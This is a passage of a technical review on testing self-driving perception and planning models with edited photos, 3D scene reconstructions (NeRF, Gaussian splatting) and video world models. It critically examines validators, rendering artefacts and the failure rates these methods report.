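A validator called OC-TSS compares the road before and after each edit. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in both images, and the validator scores their similarity from 0 for completely different roads to 1 for identical ones. Baresi and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.9, a threshold they chose by comparing 150 frames of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The validator rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from refinement and under 1% from inpainting.

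They then showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road was the same. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that 3% of images (3 of 87) were wrongly accepted. But only accepted images reach the driving model, and 3 of those 51, or about 6%, showed a different road. The share of such images among reported failures could be higher still, since a changed road can easily make a car leave its lane.

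The validator was also too strict, since people saw the same road in 16 of the 36 pairs it rejected. The segmentation network may have failed to find the road in some of those 16, and a driving model might fail on those images too. If so, the validator discards some of the hardest fair tests.

#### Making it fast enough to drive

The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look drastically different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used CycleGANs to edit frames during the drive. They trained one for each of the 27 combinations of strategy and condition, using 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames for each. This is knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. A CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per frame, which lengthened a test run of about 16 minutes by less than 2%. With instruction editing during the drive,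 the same run took 77 minutes, partly because the program had to redo many rejected images. The survey of road shapes covered images from the diffusion models, so it provides little evidence about flaws that the CycleGANs may have added.

#### What the driving tests found

Four lane-keeping models each drove under nine conditions with each of three strategies, for a total of 108 simulations. These produced 600 failures (collisions and lane departures), compared with 31 in the simulator's own conditions. Part of the difference is probably due to more driving, since the simulator offers only a few conditions. The table shows total failures across all nine conditions.

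| Driving model | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

Instruction editing exposed more than two thirds of all failures. In the three unfamiliar conditions, DAVE-2 left its lane 66 times with instruction editing, 7 times with inpainting and 4 times with refinement. Yet in a second survey, people rated the images from instruction editing least realistic and those from refinement most realistic.

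Artefacts are an obvious explanation, which Baresi and colleagues also suggest. An image can pass the validator and still mislead the driving model because it looks unnatural. They also note that the instruction-edited images were much further from the training data. The autoencoder's error reached 0.218 for these images but never exceeded 0.082 for the other two strategies.

It is also possible that inpainting makes the test too easy. It leaves the road pixels untouched, so the "night" images show a daylit road in a dark landscape, whereas real darkness and dust would affect the road too. If the test is too easy, 66 may be closer to the truth than 7.

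The refinement results support the artefact explanation but don't seem to settle the matter. Refinement redraws the road and still led to very few failures in DAVE-2. However, it starts from the inpainted picture, and its images stayed almost as close to the training data as those from plain inpainting, so it may not have darkened the road much either.

The vision transformer's results are better evidence. It failed about as often with refinement as with instruction editing, while the three convolutional models together failed 362 times with instruction editing and 46 times with refinement. If instruction editing had only produced harder weather, the transformer should also have failed clearly more often with it. The pattern would fit if convolutional networks handle flawed textures poorly, although the transformer may just be better at driving in the dark.

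Artefacts probably caused many of the 411 failures, but nobody can say how many. A control like the one in LANCE, an edit with an empty instruction, would help. If the cars also left the road after that edit, the editor would be the cause.

Some of the failures seem to reflect real weaknesses. When Baresi and colleagues trained the driving models further on a mixture of original and edited images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. They don't report a run with equally long extra training on the original images alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself rather than the edited images.

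#### City driving in CARLA

The last experiment used CARLA, a more detailed simulator, and InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and a laser scanner. Inpainting also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and the validator checked each of these classes. In ten scenarios, InterFuser committed no infractions on the original images but ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles on the edited ones. Distillation kept the extra running time to 20%.

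The 25 infractions may include some in which the edited image no longer showed a red light. A CycleGAN redraws the whole frame, and the validator compares only which pixels belong to a traffic light, so it would pass an image in which a red lamp had turned grey or green. The editing left the laser data unchanged, so InterFuser could still detect other vehicles with the scanner, but it could detect the colour of a light only from the cameras.

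### Changing the conditions in real photos

In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) applied instruction editing to 500 real street photos from Cityscapes. They used CosXLEdit, a newer editor of the same type as InstructPix2Pix, with guidance scales from 5 to 7 and instructions such as "change the weather to rainy". They made eight versions of each photo: spring, autumn, snow, rain, fog, sun, night and dawn. Human reviewers then removed images in which the layout had changed or the condition looked wrong. They kept 98% overall, from 93.2% for autumn to 100% for sun, night and dawn. All six segmentation models they tested did markedly worse in extreme conditions, and the convolutional models declined more than the transformers.

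That 98% is far higher than the 52% of instruction edits that passed in the simulator study. The newer editor and the lower guidance scale probably explain some of the gap. The standards also differed. The OC-TSS threshold rejects many valid images, while Suryanto and colleagues kept images with minor colour distortions if a person could easily recognise the main objects.

InstructPix2Pix is now badly out of date. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) compares editors on visual puzzles, such as marking the point where two lines cross. The best editor, Nano Banana Pro, met the strict criteria in 48.7% of cases, while InstructPix2Pix met them in none. This gap suggests that a current editor would follow a tester's instructions far more precisely, although drawing rain is a different skill from solving puzzles. But *DriveFlow* (2025) warns that general-purpose editors can still misplace objects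 in road scenes or leave them out.

Cars usually have several cameras, and the weather has to match in all of them. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits all views of a scene together. In a small survey, all 11 participants preferred its weather edits to those of SDEdit and another baseline in both scenes they saw.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines weather edits with new objects. Language models turn traffic rules from Germany and California into metamorphic relations. One example is that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the program adds a red light. FLUX.1-Fill, an inpainting model, adds the object, and InstructPix2Pix changes the weather. A video model then extends the edited image into a short clip. The tests used 384 short recordings of real drives and found up to 20.55% more violations than the baselines. The red-light relation holds only if the driver could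 see the new light and it applied to the car's lane.

### Adding and removing objects

When an object is added to a road photo, it needs a label. In *MObI* (2025), by Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, the tester places a 3D box in the scene and provides one reference photo of the object. A diffusion model then fills the box in the camera image and the laser data together. The box serves as the label, provided the model really fills it. Instead of relying on this, *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) fits the 3D label after an image editor has drawn the object, using a tight box that a second model puts around what actually appeared. It also rejects edits that fail checks of geometry or of the pixel changes inside the box. In video, the object must also look the same from frame to frame. *DriveWeaver* (2026), by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, achieves this by guiding the inpainting with a 3D point cloud of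 the vehicle.

The largest recent test of this kind, *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), evaluated planners, models that output the path a car should take over the next few seconds. It inserted hazards such as emerging pedestrians and collapsed road surfaces into real photos from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A vision-language model chose suitable scenes, an instruction-following image editor drew the hazards, and a reviewing model accepted 3,181 of 3,446 edits. People checked 168 of the accepted images and approved 163. All seven planners output paths into the hazard region in more than 78% of cases.

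These rates are hard to interpret alone. The inserted hazard may lie where the planner would never have driven, or so close that no plan could avoid it. Luo and colleagues report that the planned paths shifted by 1.3 to 2.2 m on average after the edit, so the planners reacted to some change in the image, but that could have been a visual flaw in the edited patch of road rather than the hazard.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed real pedestrians instead of adding hazards, so that the image with the hazard is the untouched photo. They used LaMa, an inpainting network that isn't a diffusion model. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original and in only 8.5% of the edited images. To control for artefacts, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, which changed the plans only 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. They then selected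 787 cases in which the plan made from the edited image would have passed within 1 m of the removed pedestrian. The pedestrian's presence in the original photo led to genuine avoidance in 15 of these cases (1.9%).

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, rendered 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real photos instead of using generative editing, so only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. A standard detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. They also scored each planner's original path against the new object, as a baseline for ignoring the hazard. Four of the six planners did barely better than this baseline.

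The planner AutoVLA did badly in all three studies. It entered 82% of the hazard regions in ExceptionDrive, and its safety hardly changed when Yang and colleagues restored the pedestrian. In ReactBench-AD, its planned path moved by less than 5 cm on average in 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian. The three editing techniques leave different artefacts in the image, so artefacts are unlikely to explain all three results.

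Theodoridis and colleagues tested a version of another planner, ReCogDrive, on 308 unedited photos with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead. They changed only the speed reported to the planner, so that its car appeared to be heading for a collision. The planner chose a safe path in 6.8% of these scenes, and in 54.2% after brief training on edited photos.

These results don't prove that the planners failed to see the hazard. Two of the planners, both versions of a model called Alpamayo, describe the scene in words before they plan a path. In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the description mentioned the person and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path usually didn't brake hard enough. A tester who looked only at the path would have recorded a perception failure when the model had probably detected the pedestrian.

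## What can be varied when a recorded drive is rebuilt as a 3D scene, and where do the images break?

An edited photo still shows the street from the original camera position. If a driving model changes lanes during a test, the next image has to show the street from a position the recording car never occupied. Radiance fields and Gaussian splats can render that image because they rebuild the recorded drive as a 3D scene.

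### From photos to a 3D scene

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a learned function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a density σ and a colour c. The density is close to zero in air and high inside solid objects. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows the ray r(t) = o + td from the camera centre o in the pixel's direction d and adds up the colour along it:

$$C(r)=\int_{t_n}^{t_f} T(t)\,\sigma(r(t))\,c(r(t),d)\,dt,\qquad T(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\sigma(r(s))\,ds\Big)$$

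T(t) is the fraction of light from distance t that reaches the camera, so a wall hides whatever stands behind it. In practice the renderer samples the ray at a limited number of points. A step of length δᵢ has the opacity αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ), and the integral becomes a sum:

$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

If a ray meets a bush with an opacity of 0.7 and then a solid wall, the pixel's color comes 70% from the bush and 30% from the wall.

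Training needs photos with known camera positions, which a program such as COLMAP can estimate by matching points between photos. The training program renders the pixels of those photos and adjusts the function until they match the real colours. It is not given the true shape of the street, and several shapes can reproduce the same photos equally well. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble described below.

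3D Gaussian splatting replaces the function with an explicit list of soft ellipsoids. Each one has a centre μ, an opacity, a colour that depends on the viewing direction, and a covariance Σ = RSSᵀRᵀ, in which S stretches the ellipsoid and R rotates it. Its influence at a point x is

$$G(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

The renderer projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a flat, blurred spot, sorts the spots by depth and blends them with the same sum as before. This is much faster than evaluating a function at many points along every ray. *Real2Sim* (Huang, Azfar and colleagues, 2026) rendered recorded drives at about 28 frames per second on one graphics card.

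### Separating the traffic from the street

In their basic form, both methods assume that nothing in the scene moves. Driving simulators therefore model the street and each moving vehicle separately. UniSim, a NeRF-based simulator from 2023, was an early example, and NeuRAD later improved the rendering and modelled the sensors more accurately. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, write the scene at time t as

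$$\Omega(t)=\mathcal S_{bg}\cup\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal T_k(t)\circ\mathcal V_k\Big)$$

Here S_bg is the static background, V_k is the model of vehicle k in its own coordinates, and T_k(t) is the rotation and shift that put the vehicle in its place. A tester who changes T_k moves the car, and one who leaves out V_k removes it. This gives a search four groups of parameters:

- **The tested car's own path**, which determines where the cameras are in each frame. The tester can fix it in advance or let the driving model steer.
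- **The paths of other actors**, including their position, heading and speed.
- **Insertion and removal.** Huang and colleagues, for example, copied a car and placed the copy two car lengths further along the road.
- **Sensor position**, meaning the number of cameras, their mounting points and their lenses.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, offer all four in a simulator based on Gaussian splatting, with more than 100 scanned cars to insert. An inserted car can also attack. The program generates possible paths for the attacker, predicts where the tested car will go, and picks the path i with the lowest cost:

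$$C(i)=\min_t \lVert s^{e}_t-s^{a(i)}_t\rVert+\lambda\,n_i$$

The first term is the attacker's smallest predicted distance from the tested car, and nᵢ is the number of other actors the attacker would come too close to. This search looks for crashes, which need not involve perception failures, because a car may detect its attacker perfectly and still have no way to escape.

Weather mostly can't be varied because the reconstruction contains only the conditions of the recorded drive. Pedestrians are also difficult. NeuRAD treats every actor as a rigid object, which suits a car but not a person with swinging arms and legs. OmniRe, a later splatting method, uses a flexible body model for people.

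### A shift of one lane

Suppose the recording car drove in the right-hand lane and the tester moves the camera 3.5 m to the left. The camera has a focal length of 1,250 pixels. A person stands 20 m ahead and 1 m to the right of the recorded path, but the reconstruction places them 10% too far away, at 22 m along the same line of sight.

From the recorded position the error is invisible, since every point on a line of sight falls on the same pixel. It stays small as the camera drives forward, and after 5 m the person appears only about 2 pixels from the right place. This is why the training photos do little to correct the depth. After a sideways move of b metres, however, an object at true depth Z and reconstructed depth Z′ is misplaced by

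$$f\,b\left(\frac1Z-\frac1{Z'}\right)=1250\times3.5\times\left(\frac1{20}-\frac1{22}\right)\approx 20\ \text{pixels}$$

At this distance a person is about 40 pixels wide. Even if the detector drew a perfect box around the rendered person, that box would have an IoU of only about 0.33 with the true box, so the tester would record a missed pedestrian.

Depth errors can be well above 10%. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured average relative depth errors of 30% to 37% for five splatting methods on views from a neighbouring lane. They built these scenes without laser data, which many driving simulators use to improve depth.

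Wrong depth is particularly harmful on the road surface, where it bends the lane markings. Zhou and colleagues found that training on depth maps did not fix this, because badly placed ellipsoids can still produce a depth map that looks right. They instead keep the road ellipsoids flat and penalise differences in height only within short stretches of road, so that the model can still follow a slope.

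The same move also uncovers surfaces that the recording car's cameras may never have captured. If the edge of a parked van is 10 m away, moving the camera 3.5 m sideways reveals a strip up to 7 m wide at a distance of 30 m. Other frames may have captured part of that strip. Nothing in training determines what the rest looks like, so the renderer may show a hole, a blur or floating specks there.

Moving vehicles add three problems:

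- **Ghosting.** If the estimated boxes around a moving car are slightly wrong, training tries to fit one car in several places and produces a translucent smear. Zhou and colleagues reduce this by requiring each car to follow a smooth path that a wheeled vehicle could drive.
- **Missing sides.** The recording may show only the left side of a car. NeuRAD can mirror the visible side, which works if the car is symmetrical and carries no lettering. HUGSIM's scanned cars avoid the problem because their photos were taken from all around.
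- **Baked-in light.** A car recorded in low sun keeps its highlights when the tester moves it into the shade. DecoupleGS estimates the light from the surrounding background and adjusts the car's colours. This lowered its peak angular error, a measure of mismatched lighting, from 48.5° to 6.8°, although Li and colleagues concede that cast shadows and complex reflections remain difficult. HUGSIM simply draws a soft shadow under each inserted car, as if the sun were directly overhead.

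### How much quality is lost?

Most studies test a renderer on frames left out of the recorded drive, which lie between frames used in training. Han and colleagues built a harder test, the EUVS benchmark, from places where cars had driven more than once or in different lanes. They could then train a renderer on one set of views and compare its images with real photos from another. The benchmark contains 90,810 frames from 104 cases.

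The table gives averages over nine methods. PSNR measures how closely pixels match, in decibels. Higher PSNR and lower LPIPS are better.

| New view | PSNR near the training views | PSNR in the new view | LPIPS near the training views | LPIPS in the new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring lane | 20.67 | 15.59 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Side cameras, after training on front and rear ones | 25.75 | 19.15 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
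| Different route through a junction | 20.40 | 14.15 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

A drop of 5 dB, as in the first row, means that the mean squared pixel error roughly tripled. Some of this increase could come from different lighting in the two drives. Han and colleagues chose drives with similar lighting and also tried a method that learns the lighting of each photo. That method scored better overall but still lost quality in the new views.

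Most of the benchmark also masks out everything that could move, in both training and testing, so it measures how well buildings and roads are rendered from a new viewpoint, not how a car or pedestrian looks. In a smaller test with moving objects, OmniRe lost about a quarter of its quality when rendering the side cameras' views.

Methods with better geometry did not remove the drop. Generative models gave more mixed results. *VEGS* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to guide the reconstruction of views outside the recorded range. It lost only 5% of its PSNR on the side cameras, by far the smallest loss in the benchmark, but did slightly worse than plain Gaussian splatting in the neighbouring lane.

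### Repair by diffusion models

Difix3D+ (2025) repairs the rendered images with a single-step diffusion model trained on pairs of flawed renderings and clean photos. The model also takes a nearby recorded photo as a reference. The repaired images can then serve as additional training views for the 3D scene.

*Enhancing Novel View Synthesis via Geometry Grounded Set Diffusion* (Zanjani, Cai and Habibian, 2026) compared the single-step repair with its own method, SetDiff, on Para-Lane, a dataset recorded in parallel lanes. The results below are for a shift of one lane. A higher SSIM means a closer match in local structure.

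| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting | 17.05 | 0.524 | 0.446 |
| With Difix3D repair | 17.62 | 0.470 | 0.234 |
| With SetDiff repair | 20.20 | 0.586 | 0.208 |

Difix3D nearly halved LPIPS, so its images looked much more like real photos, but SSIM fell and PSNR barely rose. One would expect these scores if the model had drawn sharp, plausible details in the wrong places. The comparison comes from a competitor, though the scores use real photos from the other lane.

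SetDiff is designed to limit such invention. It takes several reference photos at once and a map of every pixel's estimated 3D position, and uses these to look up what a damaged patch should contain. Zanjani and colleagues acknowledge that it still hallucinates when the new view barely overlaps the recorded ones, though they consider this uncommon in driving. A test search may make it more common, since nothing keeps an optimiser near the recorded path.

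Song, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ConFixGS*, check the repairs before using them. Their method starts from a network that predicts all the ellipsoids in one pass and then improves the result in five steps:

1. A diffusion model repairs a rendered view.
2. The program uses the estimated depth to project each repaired pixel into nearby recorded photos.
3. It computes the colour difference e between the pixel and the average of those photos.
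4. It gives the pixel the confidence exp(−e²/2σₑ²), where σₑ sets how quickly confidence falls.
5. It trains the 3D scene on the repaired view, with less weight on doubtful pixels.

This improved PSNR by up to 3.68 dB and cut FID by nearly half. However, the depth in step 2 comes from the reconstruction that needs repair, so a depth error can make the program compare a surface with the wrong part of a photo. If no photo shows the surface, the program has nothing to compare and assigns a fixed baseline confidence.

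Content invented by a repair model can be a bigger problem for testing than the blur it replaces. A tester can see that a smeared patch is suspect, but if the model paints clean asphalt over a smeared traffic cone, the image looks fine and the detector passes the test.

Reconstruction methods that use no repair step have also improved. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) reports clear lane markings even after a 3 m shift, but a loss of quality in the distant background.

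### Do detectors respond to the renderings as they do to photos?

Image scores matter to a tester only if they predict what the detector will do. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues ran three detectors on real nuScenes photos and on NeuRAD's renderings of the same views. They used 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain because no driving renderer could handle lens flare and spray at the time. This was an easy case because NeuRAD had trained on frames neighbouring the tested ones, though not on the tested frames themselves, and the viewpoint was not shifted sideways.

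The agreement score in the table treats the detections on the real photos as the correct answers for the renderings, then does the reverse, and averages the two results. The last two columns show mAP after fine-tuning, as explained below.

| Detector | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Agreement | mAP, real (fine-tuned) | mAP, rendered (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 32.5 | 24.5 |
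| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 |

FCOS3D lost more than half of its mAP on the renderings even with the cameras and cars still in their recorded positions. A search that used these renderings to test FCOS3D would find failures almost anywhere, and most of them would be spurious. BEVFormer is a better candidate for such a search, but it still lost about a quarter of its mAP.

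Lindström and colleagues then tried to make the detectors tolerate rendering flaws rather than improve the images. They trained a network to add typical NeRF flaws to ordinary photos and fine-tuned the detectors on the results. All three detectors performed better on rendered images. The paper describes the loss of performance on real data as little or none, but PETR lost 7 points there. Fine-tuning also changes the system under test, so the results apply to the fine-tuned detector, and that version has to be the one used in the car.

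Next, they moved the cameras sideways. The fine-tuned BEVFormer's mAP on renderings fell from 32.3 with no shift to 29.6 at 1 m and 26.9 at 2 m, a little more than half a lane. MapTRv2, a model that draws lane lines and road edges, fell from 59.2 to 39.6.

There are no real photos from these shifted positions, so the drop combines the effects of rendering flaws with those of views that are hard or unfamiliar in themselves. Another experiment suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for much of the drop. With the cameras turned by 90°, MapTRv2 scored 5.2 on a split with separate training and test locations. After training on rotated renderings, it scored 17.3, so the images must have contained far more usable information than the original model extracted. The retrained model may also have learned to compensate for flaws in the rotated renderings.

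LPIPS and FID correlated best with BEVFormer's detection agreement among the four image scores that Lindström and colleagues compared. LPIPS needs a real photo of the same view, but FID compares whole sets of images, so it also works when the camera is shifted off the recorded path. FID rose from 52 with no shift to 96 with a 2 m shift. Some of that rise may reflect different content, since a camera near the kerb captures more pavement. FID is still useful for deciding how far from the recorded path a search may move the camera.

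### Crash tests in NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses NeuRAD to test end-to-end driving models in situations modelled on Euro NCAP, the European crash-safety programme. The driving model steers the simulated car, as in the tests by Baresi and colleagues, but here NeuRAD renders each new camera image from the reconstructed street.

The scenarios come from 14 of the 150 validation sequences in nuScenes. In each one, the tested car would hit another vehicle after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. The study ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. A search could choose these changes instead.

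A run without a collision scores 5 points. Otherwise the score is 4 · max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ), where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. An impact at half of vᵣ therefore scores 2 points.

The study tested two models, UniAD and VAD, with and without a correction step that pushes the planned path away from detected objects. It also tested a simple rule that brakes when the same models detect anything less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

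| System | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, planner alone | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| VAD, planner alone | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

The stationary column is the most informative. The braking rule used detections from the same rendered images and avoided more than 90% of collisions with stationary obstacles, so the models had detected the obstacles in time. The rule always fails in the head-on scenarios because braking alone can't prevent the crash.

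#### Could the renderer have caused the crashes?

Ljungbergh and colleagues compared real and rendered images along the original 14 drives using the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the score is mAP, and the other half reflects errors in properties such as position, size and speed. UniAD scored 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on rendered ones, while VAD fell from 0.449 to 0.413.

This gap is much smaller than the ones Lindström and colleagues found. UniAD's image encoder is based on BEVFormer, the most tolerant of the three detectors they tested. NeuroNCAP also used a larger version of NeuRAD, left out pedestrians and counted only objects within VAD's range of 30 m. The NeuroNCAP result is good evidence for these two models on these drives, but not for reconstruction in general.

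In the edited scenarios, UniAD detected the stationary vehicle in at least 97% of cases at 5–25 m. For head-on vehicles, its detection rate fell from 97% at 15–25 m to 83% at 5–15 m. Nearby objects should be easier to detect, so rendering flaws are a likely cause of the drop, and Ljungbergh and colleagues report visible artefacts on very close vehicles. The criterion was lenient, since any overlap with the true box counted as a detection.

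A rendering flaw could still affect the planners in UniAD and VAD without changing the detections, because these planners use internal image features as well as the list of detected objects. But in the previous section's tests on real photos, some planners also barely reacted to visible pedestrians, so a rendering flaw is less likely to be the main cause here.

### Simulators of 2025 and 2026

A model can get the same average score on real and rendered images while making different errors. If it misses one car in the photo and another in the rendering, its NDS may not change. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro et al., 2026) therefore directly compared UniAD's outputs on real images with its outputs on images rendered by SplatAD, a splatting method for driving scenes, across all 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

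UniAD uses earlier frames as well as the current one. When only the current frame was rendered, the IoU between its detections on real and rendered images was 0.75. When the earlier frames were rendered too, the IoU fell to 0.55, and the average difference between the planned paths rose from 0.31 m to 0.61 m. A model driving in a simulator gets only rendered frames, so the IoU of 0.55 is the relevant one. Even this test only used views from the recorded path.

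Wu and colleagues have a rival method to promote, FlowSim, which predicts the driving model's internal features directly instead of rendering images. This makes it fast, but it never runs the part of the model that interprets images, so it can't replace rendering in a search for perception failures.

Li and colleagues also used UniAD to compare DecoupleGS with older simulators. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 m on real images, 0.82 m on DecoupleGS images and 0.94 m on HUGSIM images. The smallest time to collision was 3.5 s on real images, 3.3 s with DecoupleGS and 2.8 s with HUGSIM. These averages suggest that DecoupleGS images disturb UniAD less, though they don't show whether it planned the same path in each scene.

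The study's interactive tests are harder to interpret. The driving score was 0.884 in DecoupleGS and 0.682 in RealEngine, another reconstruction-based simulator. Li and colleagues present the higher score as a strength, but without a matching real drive for comparison, it could equally mean that DecoupleGS is too easy. In a separate test, UniAD's score fell from 0.725 in easy scenarios to 0.195 in extreme ones. The harder levels combined denser traffic, worse light and more aggressive drivers, so the fall can't be attributed to perception.

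AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, has a replaceable renderer. Its core program requests camera frames from a separate service, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). That service was originally NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, but the paper replaces it with a video world model.

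## Can a video world model serve as the test environment?

A video world model can replace the reconstructed street in a simulator such as AlpaSim. It predicts new camera images from patterns in its training videos, so it can show events that no test car recorded, but those events can't be checked against a recording.

### From past frames to the next ones

A world model learns the probability p(Y | X, A) of future frames Y, given past frames X and the car's path A. The same start can lead to many futures, depending on the random noise.

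Most current models use diffusion on compressed video. In *ZYT-World* (2026), by the ZYT AI Team, one cell of the compressed video covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. Several recent models use flow matching, a variant of diffusion with a simpler mixture of clean video z and noise ε:

$$z_\tau=(1-\tau)\,z+\tau\,\varepsilon$$

The network also receives the past frames and the path. It learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clean video to the noise, rather than the noise alone. The program follows that direction backwards from τ = 1 to τ = 0. A single large step would produce a blurred average of all plausible futures, so the program normally takes dozens of small ones.

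Many models generate a whole clip at once, with later frames influencing earlier ones. That doesn't suit a test in which the driving model steers, because its next decision depends on images that do not exist yet. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, therefore generate the video in short chunks C₁ to C_K, each of which depends only on earlier chunks and on the path so far:

$$p(C_1,\dots,C_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(C_k\mid C_{<k},A_{\le k})$$

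The test then runs as a loop:

1. The driving model receives the latest generated frames and outputs a path.
2. The program converts the path into camera movements.
3. The world model generates the next chunk from its own earlier frames and those movements.
4. The driving model receives the new chunk, and the loop starts again.

Whether a search is practical depends on how fast the model generates video. CausalDrive generates 12.4 frames per second on one graphics card, against about 0.3 for Vista, an open model from 2024. A 30-second test with 10 frames per second of driving therefore takes 24 seconds in CausalDrive and about 17 minutes in Vista. A search that needs a thousand such tests would take about seven hours in CausalDrive and more than eleven days in Vista. Developers obtain the fast models by knowledge distillation, which cuts the number of denoising steps from dozens to four or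 fewer.

The tester also has to decide who controls the other road users. With layout conditioning, the tester supplies a box for every vehicle and pedestrian in every frame, often with a lane map and traffic light states, and the model fills in the appearance. The boxes can also serve as labels, but the other drivers follow a script. If the model receives only the tested car's path, it can make other drivers react, but the tester gets no list of what is in the image. Text prompts are mostly useful for setting the weather and time of day.

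### Demonstrations and announcements

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce laser-scanner data along with camera images. Engineers can control it through the car's path, the scene layout and text prompts. The published clips include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo says that Gaussian splats break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its own model stays realistic and consistent. The claim about splats fits the measurements from neighbouring lanes in the previous section, but Waymo offers only clips, and no error measurements, for the claim about its own model. Realistic clips don't show whether a detector would respond to a simulated elephant as it would to a real one.

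The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes GAIA-2, a model from the British company Wayve that generates consistent video across several camera views in British, American and German settings. Its inputs cover the car's own motion, other road users, the environment and the road. Hu, one of the developers, lists safety-critical cases and the re-simulation of existing scenarios among the model's strengths.

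Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many, and ten times as much training data, according to EVMagz. Wayve presents GAIA-3 as an evaluation tool. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to the company, early studies found a close match between tests in GAIA-3 and real driving, and a fivefold fall in the rejection rate of synthetic tests. This is the right kind of evidence, but a fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. As with reconstructions, the tests and real driving could also match closely on average but produce different failures.

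NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is a general model for robots and vehicles, and OmniDreams is its world model for driving. Outside groups have tested Cosmos 3, and the same is true of Vista and Epona, an open model from 2025, so the public evidence about defects comes mostly from these models. The ZYT AI Team compares several driving models as follows:

| Model | Cameras | Generated at one time | Minute-long video |
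|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Front only | Whole clip | No |
| GAIA-2 | 5 | Whole clip | No |
| Epona | Front only | One frame | Yes |
| OmniDreams | 4 | Short chunk | Yes |
| ZYT-World | 7 | One compressed time step | Yes |

### What goes wrong in the generated world

A world model may ignore the path it is given. In ordinary driving, the past frames usually show what the car will do next, so a network can probably predict most training videos without relying much on the path. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the car's real path with a lane change, an acceleration, a deceleration or a stop. On scenes from the nuPlan dataset, Vista's average deviation from the requested path was almost seven times that of Cosmos 3. In one requested right turn, Vista's view hardly turned.

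This matters for perception if the tester calculates the labels from the requested path. With the camera from the previous section, a sideways error of 1.8 m shifts a person who is 20 m away by about 110 pixels in the image. The person is about 40 pixels wide, so a perfect detection would not overlap the expected box.

Errors also build up over time, because the model takes its own flawed frames as input. *WAM-SIM0.1* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift in the road and background, drift in the identity of road users, and a general loss of image quality. To reduce these errors, it adds a memory that generated frames cannot overwrite, containing the lane map, real reference photos for each location, and pictures of each road user from its first appearance. In minute-long videos, the memory raised a score for consistent identity from 0.322 to 0.547. Road users that reappeared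 after being hidden passed an identity check in 53.5% of cases, compared with 46.1% for a baseline without the memory. A test of whether a tracker can follow a pedestrian behind a parked van would therefore often be unfair, because a different pedestrian may come out.

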